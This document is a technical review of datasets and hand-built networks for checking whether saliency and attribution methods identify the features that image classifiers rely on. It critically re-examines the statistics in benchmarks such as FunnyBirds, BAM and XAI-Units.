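This gives 90 pictures of each kind, so the presence of a person no longer helps to predict a racket. Half of the pictures with grey boxes and half of those with pasted objects contain a racket, so these artefacts don't help either. The method is less successful when two objects rarely appear together. It then pastes in the missing object or covers the one that is there, so every picture with a pasted object contains the first object and no picture with a grey box does.

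Plumb and colleagues evaluated the retrained networks mainly on unedited photographs, so that recognising editing artefacts would not help. The improvement on COCO was modest. The gap in performance between pictures with and without the second object shrank by 14% when the first object was present and by 28% when it was absent. The corresponding gaps shrank much more, by 82% and 76%, for a network that distinguished runways from streets. Before retraining, covering the aeroplanes in a runway picture changed this network's answer about half the time.

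An attribution method should therefore give aeroplanes less importance in the retrained runway network than in the original one. The COCO networks would be a harder test because the difference between them is smaller.

### Pairs that differ in one object or attribute

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model called Flux2 to make more precise edits than grey boxes allow, such as changing the colour of a bird's wing. They used these edits to test sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of units, with only a few active at once. Researchers hope that each unit stands for a recognisable concept.

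Klotz and colleagues' synCUB dataset consists of pairs of bird photographs that should differ in one attribute, such as whether the breast is solid or spotted. Flux2 receives the original photograph, a reference picture of a bird with the desired attribute, and an instruction to keep the original bird's identity, pose and background. In synCOCO, Flux2 removes every object of one kind, such as umbrellas, and should preserve the rest of the scene. Klotz and colleagues didn't add objects, because the results would often have been implausible.

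Klotz and colleagues trained a classifier on the original photographs to check the edits. It flagged a pair of pictures if it misclassified the edited feature in either one. People then reviewed the flagged pairs in synCUB and every pair that the researchers kept in synCOCO.

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Share flagged by the classifier | 54% | 72% |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |

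The classifier was a poor substitute for human reviewers. They rejected 36% of the synCOCO pairs it had passed, mostly because part of the object was still there. They also rejected 37% of the pairs they checked from those it had flagged, though they had prioritized flagged pairs with rare objects.

synCUB probably contains more errors than synCOCO, because nobody had to review the pairs that the classifier passed. In a later blind check, reviewers rejected 11% of a sample of these and 21% of a sample of flagged pairs. The original review had removed only 130 pairs, or about 8% of those flagged. More than a tenth of the final pairs may therefore be faulty.

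To score an autoencoder, Klotz and colleagues first find up to three units whose activity best matches each concept in the original photographs. They then check how these units respond to the edits. If a breast changes from solid to spotted, a unit for "spotted" should switch on and the units for "solid" should switch off. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

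where Δ_add is the average change in whether any unit for the added attribute is active, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed one. The highest possible score is 2 for synCUB and 1 for synCOCO, which has only removals.

The score was close to zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activity, as it should be. Klotz and colleagues also confirmed that the units for unedited attributes stayed stable.

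A unit can match a concept in ordinary photographs without responding properly when only that concept changes. In one common type of autoencoder, longer lists of units matched the bird attributes better, up to 2,048 units, but the response to edits peaked with far fewer units and then fell sharply. Perhaps some units were responding to features that usually accompany the attribute.

These scores show whether a unit responds to a feature, but not whether a classifier relies on it. To measure the feature's importance to a classifier, a tester would have to run the classifier on the same pairs and compare its outputs.

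### Lesions in brain scans

Realistic edits are especially attractive in medicine. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, objects that covering part of an image with preset values produces implausible pictures, and uses a generative network to change medical scans instead. Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026), in *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, generate lesions inside a region that the user chooses. Their method, LLIFT, combines a healthy scan x with generated content g by means of a mask m, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside:

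$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot g$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Pixels outside the region are therefore the same as in the healthy scan, so any change in a model's output must be caused by pixels inside the region.

Wilming and colleagues compare two image generators. One is a GAN, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. They trained it on scans labelled only "healthy" or "pathological". The other is Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model pretrained on a large collection of images. They trained it further on scans with lesions, using boxes to mark where to generate content. These boxes came from other scans, so neither generator learned from the true locations of the lesions.

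However, the training scans came from healthy young adults, and the lesions in them were artificial patches of smoothed noise, so LLIFT has not yet been shown to reproduce actual disease.

Wilming and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the features that a standard network extracts from them. A lower value means the sets are more alike.

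| Distance from the scans with lesions | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited healthy scans | 41.75 | 5.84 |
| Scans with generated lesions | 41.69 | 7.61 |

By this measure, adding lesions with the GAN brought the scans no closer to the lesion scans, and the diffusion model moved them slightly further away. Wilming and colleagues reply that a small edit barely affects a measure of the whole image. That is reasonable, but then the evidence for realism comes almost entirely from looking at examples. Some GAN lesions had artefacts related to the box, and some diffusion edits produced missing tissue or other structures that did not look like lesions. The baselines are too different to say which generator is better.

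For testing attribution methods, the known location matters more than realism. But knowing where the lesion is doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on these scans relies on it. If only the "pathological" scans have generated patches, the classifier could learn to detect a seam or the generator's typical texture. Generating healthy tissue in similar boxes in the other scans would be a good control. The tissue outside the box could also act as a suppressor, in which case a correct map might highlight it.

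### Removing a boat from a harbour

Suppose that a tester wants to know how much a scene classifier relies on the boat in a photograph of a harbour. The boat has a reflection in the water. An edit might remove the boat and leave the reflection, or remove both. Here are some invented values for the classifier's confidence in "harbour":

| | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| With boat | 0.90 | 0.85 |
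| Without boat | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Removing only the boat lowers the confidence by 0.20, and removing both the boat and its reflection lowers it by 0.45. If the reflection is already gone, removing the boat lowers it by 0.40. These numbers measure different effects, so the tester has to decide whether "boat" includes the reflection and should use the same definition when scoring a saliency map. If the edit removed both, importance assigned to the reflection should count towards the boat.

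If the inpainting program leaves a smear on the water, the smear may cause part of the fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.45. The tester can check this by using the same program to refill an equally large patch of open water. If the confidence then falls from 0.90 to 0.82, refilling accounts for about 0.08 of the original fall, which leaves 0.37 for the boat and its reflection. This correction is rough, because the two effects may not simply add together. Open water is also easier to fill convincingly than the gap behind a boat, so the tester should try several patches, some with more complicated textures.

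She can also remove the boat and its reflection and then paste the same pixels back. The result can then differ from the original photograph only outside their outlines, such as by a halo around the boat or a slight change in the colour of the sky. If the confidence returns to 0.90, these changes have little effect on it for this picture. But the test can't show whether the smear affects the confidence, because the boat and its reflection cover it again.

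A person should also confirm that the boat is gone, since the synCOCO reviews suggest that people are better at this than a classifier. Automatic checks can also bias the results. If the tester keeps only the pairs in which a classifier stops detecting a boat, she is selecting edits that have a large effect on that classifier, and probably on similar networks. People can easily miss small changes far from the boat, but subtracting one picture from the other will reveal those changes.

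These controls are still necessary when the tester only wants to know which of two networks relies more on the boat, because the same artefacts may affect the two networks differently. A smear on the water might disturb a scene classifier much more than an object classifier, so the tester should run the controls on both. A rendering program avoids most of these problems because it can leave out the boat and recompute the water.

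## Rendered scenes and hand-built models whose parts can be removed

A program renders each scene from a list of objects with their shapes, colours and positions. To remove a boat, a tester deletes it from the list and renders the scene again, which leaves no smear or halo where the boat was.

BAM and label reassignment set up the training data so that one feature should matter more than another. With rendered scenes, researchers can instead measure importance after training a network, by cleanly removing parts from the test pictures and seeing how much the output changes. They then score attribution methods against these measurements.

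### Importance by removal

The importance of part j to a network's score f for a class is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x\setminus j)$$

where x is the full picture and x∖j is the same scene without part j. This is the subtraction that testers use with edited photographs. It gives misleading answers when parts are redundant.

Suppose that one network recognises a species of bird by its beak or its tail, either of which is enough, while another network needs both. Their scores for the species would be:

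| Visible parts | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Beak and tail | 1 | 1 |
| Tail only | 1 | 0 |
| Beak only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

For the first network, removing either the beak or the tail alone doesn't change the score, so both have an importance of 0. But removing both lowers the score to 0. For the second network, removing either part lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two importances add up to 2 even though the score is 1.

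Shapley values would be 0.5 for each part in both networks. These values would be too high for the first network and too low for the second when compared with the effects of single removals. A saliency map that highlighted the beak and tail for the first network would also count as a false positive, even though the network uses only those parts.

Removing parts in combination solves most of this problem. A bird with five removable parts has only 2⁵ = 32 versions, so a tester could render them all, find any redundant pairs and calculate exact Shapley values.

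### Birds with five removable parts

The best-known dataset of this kind comes from Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*. They built it and measured importance as follows:

1. They modelled a plain bird's body and a stock of parts to attach to it: 4 beaks, 3 types of eyes, 4 types of feet, 9 tails and 6 types of wings.
2. They defined each species, or class, as a unique combination of five parts. There are 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 combinations, from which they drew 50 at random.
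3. They rendered 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints.
4. In half of the training set, they removed between zero and five parts from each bird at random. A bird without a tail may fit several species, so they trained the networks to give equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.
5. They removed parts from the test pictures and recorded how much the score for the bird's species fell.

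The fourth step keeps images with parts removed similar to the ones the networks were trained on. Hesse and colleagues also checked that networks could do no better than chance at classifying a bird with no parts left, so the background doesn't reveal the species.

The species are still highly redundant, as a calculation that is not in their paper shows. For any species, 21 of the other 2,591 combinations differ from it in only one part. The chance that none of the other 49 species is among those 21 is about

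$$\left(1-\frac{21}{2591}\right)^{49}\approx 0.67$$

For about two-thirds of species, any four of the five parts are enough to identify the species. An ideal network would therefore stay fully confident when any one part was removed, and a test based on the drop in confidence would give all five parts zero importance.

Hesse and colleagues avoid this by measuring the drop in the logit, which can fall while the confidence hardly changes. One drawback is that the logits of all the classes can fall equally without affecting the prediction. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time treats each part as if the network processed it separately, which need not be true. They consider this simplification acceptable because most attribution methods also give one number per feature.

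### What the birds revealed about attribution methods

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Their overall score, from 0 to 1, averages three measures: whether the explanation picks out the parts the answer needs and leaves out the rest, ranks the parts correctly, and highlights different parts for different species.

BagNet had the highest score, at 0.90. This network classifies small patches of the picture separately and adds up the results, so a map of the patches' contributions comes close to describing what it computes. Removing one part at a time also suits it unusually well. Its score therefore reflects the network as much as the explanation method.

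Integrated Gradients had the highest average score among the methods that work with all three standard networks. It scored 0.85 on VGG16 (an older convolutional network), 0.81 on ResNet-50 and 0.82 on a vision transformer. Grad-CAM scored 0.86, 0.69 and 0.66 on the same networks, so a test on VGG16 alone would have ranked it above Integrated Gradients. Methods generally did better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. Chefer LRP, a method designed for transformers, scored 0.86 on the vision transformer.

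LIME picked out the right parts about as well as Integrated Gradients. Its overall score of about 0.3 is misleadingly low because Hesse and colleagues treated its output as an unranked list of important regions and gave it zero for the two qualities that require a ranking.

Ranking the parts was the main weakness of every method. For each picture, Hesse and colleagues ranked the five parts by the drop in the logit and by the attribution method's importance values, then correlated the two rankings. They rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, which makes 0.5 the score for no relationship. Here are some of the average correlations on the usual scale, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order:

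| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

RISE hides random areas of the picture many times and averages the effects. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, ranked the parts hardly better than chance.

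Flaws in the methods may not fully explain the low figures for ResNet-50. If the network has plenty of other evidence for a class, removing one part may change its logit only slightly, and the order of five such small changes may mean little. Rendering the birds with two or three parts missing would help show whether this happened.

ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answers by matching image patches to training examples, had a correlation of −0.52. About a quarter of its patches didn't touch a bird part. But its ranking also depends on how a tester converts matched patches into importance for each part. Hesse and colleagues spread the importance over a rectangle around each patch, and say there may be no single correct way to do this conversion.

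Small differences in the scores are not reliable. Retraining a network changed the overall score by up to 0.039 in the cases checked, and changed some components of the score by as much as 0.13 for the vision transformer. Using a larger test set of 2,500 pictures changed the scores much less.

The birds look like simple cartoons. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed.

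### Questions that select an object

Researchers can also use rendered scenes without removing anything. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests attribution methods on a network that answers questions about pictures by choosing one of 28 answers. The pictures are in the style of CLEVR, an earlier dataset of rendered geometric objects on a plain grey surface. Each picture contains 3 to 10 objects, which vary in colour, material, size and shape.

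In CLEVR-XAI, the question determines which objects in a picture are relevant. When the question is about the colour of the small cube, the cube is relevant and a nearby sphere is not. A question about the sphere's material reverses this, although the picture is the same. The program that writes the questions also identifies the relevant objects, so nobody has to label them. The dataset has 10,000 pictures, with 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve counting or comparing several.

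Arras and colleagues use the pictures unaltered, so the network never sees anything unfamiliar, but they have to assume that it relies mainly on the objects the question asks about. The plain background contains no information about the answer, which supports part of this assumption. The objects are also often close together or partly hidden, which makes it harder for the network to recognise an object from the empty space around it. Because the network may not use the whole object, they require only that most of the importance fall within it.

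But the network might still use the other objects. To find the small cube, it may have to rule out the sphere, and changing the sphere into a small cube could change its answer. Removing the sphere wouldn't change the correct answer, so a tester could render the scene without it and see whether the network's output stays the same. The new scene would still resemble the training images as long as at least three objects remained. She couldn't remove the cube, because the question makes no sense without it, but she could render it in another colour.

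Comparing two questions about the same picture requires only the weaker assumption that the cube should matter more when the question is about the cube than when it is about the sphere. This can hold even if the network uses both objects each time. BAM similarly compares an object classifier with a scene classifier, but comparing questions needs only one network.

### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

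In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extended the bird experiments to three other kinds of data. They trained one model on each and measured its performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1.

- **Silhouettes.** They turned the birds into white shapes on black. Some species differed only in colour, so they kept 47 of the 50. To remove a part, they paint its pixels black. A ResNet-50 had an F1 score of 0.89.
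- **Time series.** They followed the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance of each point from the centre, which gives a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. To remove a part, they delete it from the picture and trace the outline again. A classifier for time series had an F1 score of 0.63.
- **Tables.** Each row has three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) is greater than 0.6. Instead of removing a number, they lower it by one step. A small neural network had an F1 score of 0.98.

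They tested nine attribution methods, though not all nine on every kind of data. One of their measures treats the measured importances and the method's values as distributions and calculates how much they overlap. Its maximum is 1:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
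| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions of interest) | – | 0.39 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

KernelSHAP is a general-purpose version of SHAP, and T-SHAP adapts SHAP to stretches of a time series. DeepLIFT traces the difference between an input and a baseline back through the network, and LORE looks for simple decision rules near the input.

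Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is reliable across all three. That seems right, but the rankings within each column are weak evidence about which method is best. The gradient methods had a small lead in overlap for silhouettes, but their scores varied so much between pictures (a standard deviation of about 0.43) that the lead means little. LIME had the worst overlap but was clearly the best on the other two measures, probably because it ignored the black background.

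The gradient's near-perfect score on tables follows almost directly from the definition of importance. Lowering a feature by one step of 0.01 gives

$$g_j = f(x_j)-f(x_j-0.01)\approx 0.01\times\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

with the other two features held fixed. This is the gradient times a constant, and the constant makes no difference to the overlap. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a row of zeros, so they answer a different question, and their lower scores don't show that they answer it badly.

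The removals are also less clean than in the original pictures. Removing an eye from a bird's head leaves a black hole in the silhouette, whereas a renderer would show the head behind it. In the time series, removing a tail can change the length of the outline, which shifts the position of every later point. Keeping the same centre, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do, doesn't prevent this.

They argue that the low accuracy on time series does not invalidate their results, because removal measures what the model uses whether or not its answers are correct. This is an advantage over arguments from the training data. BAM, for example, needs networks that have learned their tasks, but g_j can be measured even for a model that performs at chance.

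A weak model can still make a poor test. If no removal has much effect on its output, scaling the importances into a distribution makes tiny, erratic changes look like clear differences in importance. Reporting the unscaled changes, and leaving out inputs where they are all close to zero, would reveal this. Attribution methods may also perform differently on a model that does its task well, which is usually the kind people want to explain.

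### A network that counts colours

Removing parts of a scene shows how a trained network responds to a few altered pictures, but not the rule behind its responses. Researchers can know the rule completely if they write the network's weights by hand.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, do this because a trained network may ignore features that its designers meant it to use. They trained a network on two pictures, one per class, each with a shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both correctly, and still did when given only the edge shapes. Given only the central shapes, it was right once, which is no better than guessing. Two pictures are too few to prove that it completely ignored the centre, but it clearly didn't use both shapes equally.

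Their hand-built network identifies the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. It uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole number x, the combination

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 if it isn't. Subtracting two of these gives a detector for a single number N:

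$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue. To detect orange, with the values (255, 127, 0), the network computes

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(r)+I_{127}(g)+I_{0}(b)-2\big)$$

This is 3 − 2 = 1 if all three values match, and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, so every orange pixel adds the same amount to the "orange" score. Pixels in the other patches raise the scores of rival colours, which lowers the confidence in orange. The background has no effect.

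Zhang and colleagues compared saliency maps with these known contributions. Integrated Gradients failed their test with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background, a slightly lighter shade (20, 20, 20). LIME's result depended on which program divided the picture into patches. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often confused those that supported an answer with those that counted against it.

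They also used the network to check deletion tests and insertion tests, which add pixels in order of importance instead of removing them. To imitate how a trained network reacts to unfamiliar pictures, they gave the network extra connections that respond unpredictably to any colour outside its fixed set. With these connections, the methods' ranking on the insertion test had a correlation of only 0.02 with their ranking against the known contributions, compared with 0.42 without them. For the deletion test, the correlation was 0.47 with the connections and 0.61 without. This supports the objection that unfamiliar pictures distort these tests, though neither test was very accurate even without the distortion.

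### Small networks that test one behaviour each

*XAI-Units* applies the same idea to much simpler rules, each with its own dataset and hand-built network. Most of the data are tables of numbers. One network outputs a weighted sum, and others compute a logical "and" or "or". In another, one feature can cancel the effect of a second.

Even when a network's rule is known, there is more than one way to divide importance among its features. Suppose a network outputs x unless the cancelling feature c is 1, when it outputs 0. If x and c are both 1, removing x alone changes nothing. The package therefore removes c first, which raises the output from 0 to 1 and gives c an importance of −1. It then removes x, which lowers the output back to 0 and gives x an importance of 1. Removing them in the opposite order would give both an importance of 0.

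For "and" and "or", the inputs and the output are 1 for true and −1 for false. When both inputs of an "or" are true, the package switches both to false and divides the change in the output, which is 2, equally between them. Switching them one at a time would give each a contribution of zero. The package treats "and" the same way, so an attribution method gets a perfect score if it assigns 1 to each input, even though the two rules respond very differently when only one input changes.

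The known answers helped to expose a fault in a popular software library. DeepLIFT had a very large error on a network in which some features add the same amount to every class's logit and so don't affect the prediction. *XAI-Units* traced the error to the library, which applied a normalisation step to the wrong kind of output. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On a trained network, the uncorrected version had an error of only 0.002, so a test on trained networks alone would probably have missed the fault.

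The package also includes pictures of geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, but no hand-built networks for them. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, three attribution methods put about 95% of the importance on the shape for a convolutional network and about 70% for a vision transformer. *XAI-Units* suggests that the transformer may concentrate less on one area. But nobody measured what the transformer used, so the other 30% could be an error in the maps, or the transformer could have relied partly on the background.

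### How far hand-built results carry over

A hand-built network can be misleading because it computes things more neatly than a trained one. On the cancellation task, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had an average error of about 0.18 for the hand-built network but only 0.06 for trained ones. This is probably because the hand-built network cancels a feature inside a single unit, which then has a gradient of zero, while training spreads the cancellation over many units. Someone who tested these methods only on the hand-built network would have rejected them for a problem that is much smaller in trained networks. The trained networks also followed the intended rule only approximately, so some of the remaining error may come from the networks rather than the methods.

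Zhang and colleagues argue that failing on one hand-built network shows that a method does not always work, but that a method that passes may still fail on other networks. Failures caused by a method's software or settings are the most likely to recur elsewhere. For example, the wrong baseline can also make Integrated Gradients overlook a black object in a photograph.

FunnyBirds uses standard networks trained on images, which is closer to ordinary practice but leaves the rule each network follows uncertain. If a method ranks the bird parts badly, that result is more relevant to someone with a trained classifier, but it is harder to interpret because the measured importances may not reveal redundancy between parts.

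A relative comparison avoids the problem of dividing importance among features. A tester can build two copies of a network that outputs a weighted sum, and double the weight of one feature in the second copy. Under any reasonable definition, that feature should matter more in the second copy for any input where it isn't zero. If a method doesn't detect this, its software probably has a fault, and testing the method on trained networks is of little use until someone finds the fault.

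## Checking that the intended ranking holds

A ranking based on the training data is a prediction about the networks. If nobody has checked it and an attribution method disagrees with it, the method may be wrong or the ranking may be. A full check has these steps:

1. Write down which feature should matter more, in which networks and pictures, and how big a difference would count as confirmation.
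2. Measure each network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures.
3. Run a removal test. Delete one feature and record the change in accuracy, confidence and logits.
4. Run a keep-only test on each feature.
5. Run a swap test. Combine features that point to different answers, and count which one the network follows.
6. Repeat the edits on parts of the picture that shouldn't matter, to see how much of the change comes from the editing itself.
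7. Put an interval around every figure.
8. Train each network several times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the pictures.
9. For a graded series, test for a trend across all the levels, then check whether neighbouring levels differ.
10. If any of these results influenced the choice of networks or levels, confirm them on new pictures.

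Yang and Kim used one network of each kind to carry out steps 2 to 4, except for the logits and some of the keep-only tests. Their figures confirm that the object matters more to the object model than to the scene model, but give weaker support to BAM's other two rankings.

### The object model and the scene model

Yang and Kim removed objects by going back to the original scene photographs, and removed scenes by filling the background with grey. With about 10,000 test pictures, the accuracies were:

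| Test pictures | Object model f_o | Scene model f_s |
|---|---|---|
| Composites | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Objects on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scenes without objects | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The two figures near 10% don't show that the intended ranking holds, because any network would get about 10% on these tests. Each object appears equally often in every scene, so even a scene model that relies heavily on objects can't infer the scene from an object on grey. The figures do confirm that the networks found no leak between the two kinds of label. The standard error is about 0.3 points, so a leak that raised accuracy to 11% would probably have shown up.

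f_o's accuracy on composites shows that it uses the object, since it would score 10% from the scenery alone. Likewise, f_s's accuracy of 94.0% shows that it uses the scenery.

The remaining two figures, 93.1% and 95.5%, show that neither network needs the other feature. They don't show how often the other feature changes an answer, because gains and losses can cancel out. The first version of the paper also reports that 98.3% of f_s's correct answers stayed correct when the object was removed, while its overall accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.6%. (The later version gives 95.5% instead of 93.6%.) By the first version's figures, about 1.6% of all pictures went from right to wrong and 1.2% from wrong to right. Another 4.8% were wrong both times, perhaps with different wrong answers.

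Removing the object therefore changed the scene model's answer in 3–8% of pictures and the object model's answer in at least 81%, the difference between 91.1% and 9.7%. By the same calculation, removing the scenery changed the object model's answer in 5–10% of pictures and the scene model's answer in at least 84%. Small differences between training runs are unlikely to reverse gaps this large.

The first version also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are and is 0 if they are identical. When the answer stayed the same, the median divergence between pictures with and without the irrelevant feature was about 8 × 10⁻⁸ for both networks. The feature could still have had an effect, because the divergence is always tiny when a network is nearly certain both times. For example, if the total probability of the wrong classes rises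 tenfold, from one in 90 million to one in 9 million, the divergence is only about 7 × 10⁻⁸, although the correct class has lost 2.3 logits of its lead over the others. Several of the attribution methods that Yang and Kim test explain the logit, so a check should report changes in the logit too.

### Ten graded models and two levels

In the graded datasets, the dog appears in a share k of the scene classes, and its importance should fall as k rises. Yang and Kim tested this on bamboo forests, which have a dog in training at every k. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies:

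| k | With dog | Without dog | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 0.8 | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

Yang and Kim conclude that the drop generally decreases as k increases, and the rank correlation between the two is strong, at about −0.82. But the drops form two levels, averaging 18 points for k up to 0.6 and 0 from 0.7 onwards. A series with exactly two levels, split at the same place, would have a rank correlation of −0.85, so the observed correlation is not evidence of ten distinct levels.

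The differences within each level are too small to interpret. Each graded dataset has 10,000 pictures in ten classes. If a tenth of them are for testing, as in BAM's main dataset, there are about 100 test pictures of bamboo forests. Yang and Kim don't state the number, but the *BAM* package includes a validation folder of 100 bamboo forests for another of its metrics. The accuracies are also all whole percentages, which is consistent with 100 test pictures.

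With n test pictures, of which b go from right to wrong when the dog disappears and c go from wrong to right, the drop is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

At k = 0.1, if 19 pictures went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the standard error is 3.9 points. The 95% interval for the drop then runs from about 11 to 27 points. Two drops of this size would have to differ by about 11 points before anyone could be confident that one was really larger, but the six drops in the upper level differ by at most 7. Their standard deviation is 2.8 points, less than expected from sampling error alone. By contrast, the fall from 14 points at k = 0.6 to −1 at k = 0.7 is more than three times its standard error.

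A standard trend test wouldn't reveal this problem. Ten drops in random order would show such a strong correlation only about 0.4% of the time, which rules out a flat line but not two levels. The tester should therefore also look for a trend within each level. In the upper level, the rank correlation is −0.6, and six values in random order would give a correlation at least that negative about one time in eight. In the lower level it is +0.6, which is the wrong direction, but with only four values this means very little.

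If the true drops fell evenly from 20 points to 0, neighbouring levels would differ by about 2 points. Distinguishing them would take roughly 2,000 to 3,000 test pictures of bamboo forests, more than the whole graded dataset contains.

The sudden change between 0.6 and 0.7 may occur because the network tends to confuse bamboo forests with one other scene. As long as that scene has no dogs, the dog helps the network tell the two apart, and a bamboo forest without its dog looks like the other scene. The dog stops helping once the other scene has dogs too, so the drop would disappear at k = 0.7 if that scene was the seventh class to receive them. Accuracy with the dog present also changes at this point, from an average of 96% to 93%, which again suggests that the dog stopped being useful. A tester could check this by listing the wrong answers that the first six networks give when the dog is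 missing. If this explanation is right, changing the order in which the classes received dogs would change where the step occurs.

The results at k = 0.9 also show that a network may not rely on a feature even when it carries information about the class. Only one class had no dogs, so a network could have learned to name that class whenever the dog was missing. It would then have misclassified bamboo forests with the dog removed, but removing the dog didn't lower accuracy.

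Accuracy is also a crude measure, because a model's answer changes only when another class scores higher than the correct one. The average change in the logit might fall gradually over ten steps, even if accuracy falls in a single step. The models are available, so someone could measure this without training new ones.

### Distractors and the pixels they cover

BAM's third ranking concerns a single network. Yang and Kim claim that an object is less important to the scene model than the scenery it covers. As evidence, they report that the model is more accurate without the objects, and that its confidence rises for 86.7% of the pictures it classified correctly and stays roughly the same for the rest.

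The 86.7% in the text seems to come from the wrong column of the accompanying table. That column is for the object model. The scene model's figure is 79.5%, which is still a clear majority.

The rise in accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5% appears only in the paper's later version (November 2019). In the first version, accuracy fell slightly, to 93.6%. The gap between 93.6% and 95.5% is several times larger than the sampling error on 10,000 pictures. Yang and Kim may have retrained the network or rebuilt the scenes between versions. Either way, the direction of this small change is unreliable.

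The more serious problem is the step from confidence to importance. An object that lowers the network's confidence does influence the network. Such an object is a distractor, a feature that carries no information about the label but still changes the output. Here are some invented values for the scene model's confidence in "bedroom", depending on what is in one region of the picture:

| Contents of the region | Confidence |
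|---|---|
| Neutral filler | 0.90 |
| Dog | 0.70 |
| Original scenery | 0.92 |

Replacing the dog with the original scenery raises the confidence by 0.22, as Yang and Kim's argument requires. Compared with the filler, however, the dog lowers the confidence by 0.20, while the scenery raises it by only 0.02. The scenery is therefore more important if importance means support for the answer. If it means influence in either direction, the dog is ten times as important, and a saliency map that highlights it is correct.

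Yang and Kim use only the positive values in a saliency map, which suits the first meaning. But a positive value indicates support only in some methods. In Integrated Gradients, it means that the pixel raised the score relative to the baseline. In a plain gradient map, it means that slightly increasing the pixel's value would raise the score, which could be true of a pixel in a distracting dog.

No filler is neutral, although the table assumes one is. A grey patch might itself affect the network's output. A better test is to replace the dog with each of the other nine objects, in the same place and at about the same size. The scene model was trained on all ten kinds of object in every scene, so none of these combinations is new to it. If its output hardly varies, the choice of object has little effect. The tester can then paste in a patch of scenery with the same outline, taken from another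 photograph of a bedroom. Comparing the outputs for this patch and for the objects shows how much the presence of an object affects the network, with the border and the hidden area held nearly constant.

Suppressor variables, unlike distractors, help the network. Clark and colleagues point out that most published benchmarks exclude realistic correlations between objects and backgrounds, and therefore suppressors. BAM is one of these benchmarks, but a tester who builds a dataset with such correlations would have to check for both distractors and suppressors.

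### Swap tests

A removal test on the graded models shows how they respond when the dog is missing from a scene that always had one, but not when a dog appears in a scene that never had one. At k = 0.1, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so a dog in a bedroom gives the network conflicting cues. It will predict "bamboo forest" if it relies on the dog and "bedroom" if it relies on the scenery.

The *BAM* package has a folder of 200 pictures of dogs in bedrooms, intended for comparing saliency maps across the graded models. Yang and Kim checked the ranking on bamboo forests, where the dog always supports the correct answer. In a bedroom, the dog counts against the correct answer unless the model was trained on bedrooms with dogs. The ranking may therefore not hold for the bedroom pictures. Anyone could check this with the released files, and a tester should do so before using the pictures.

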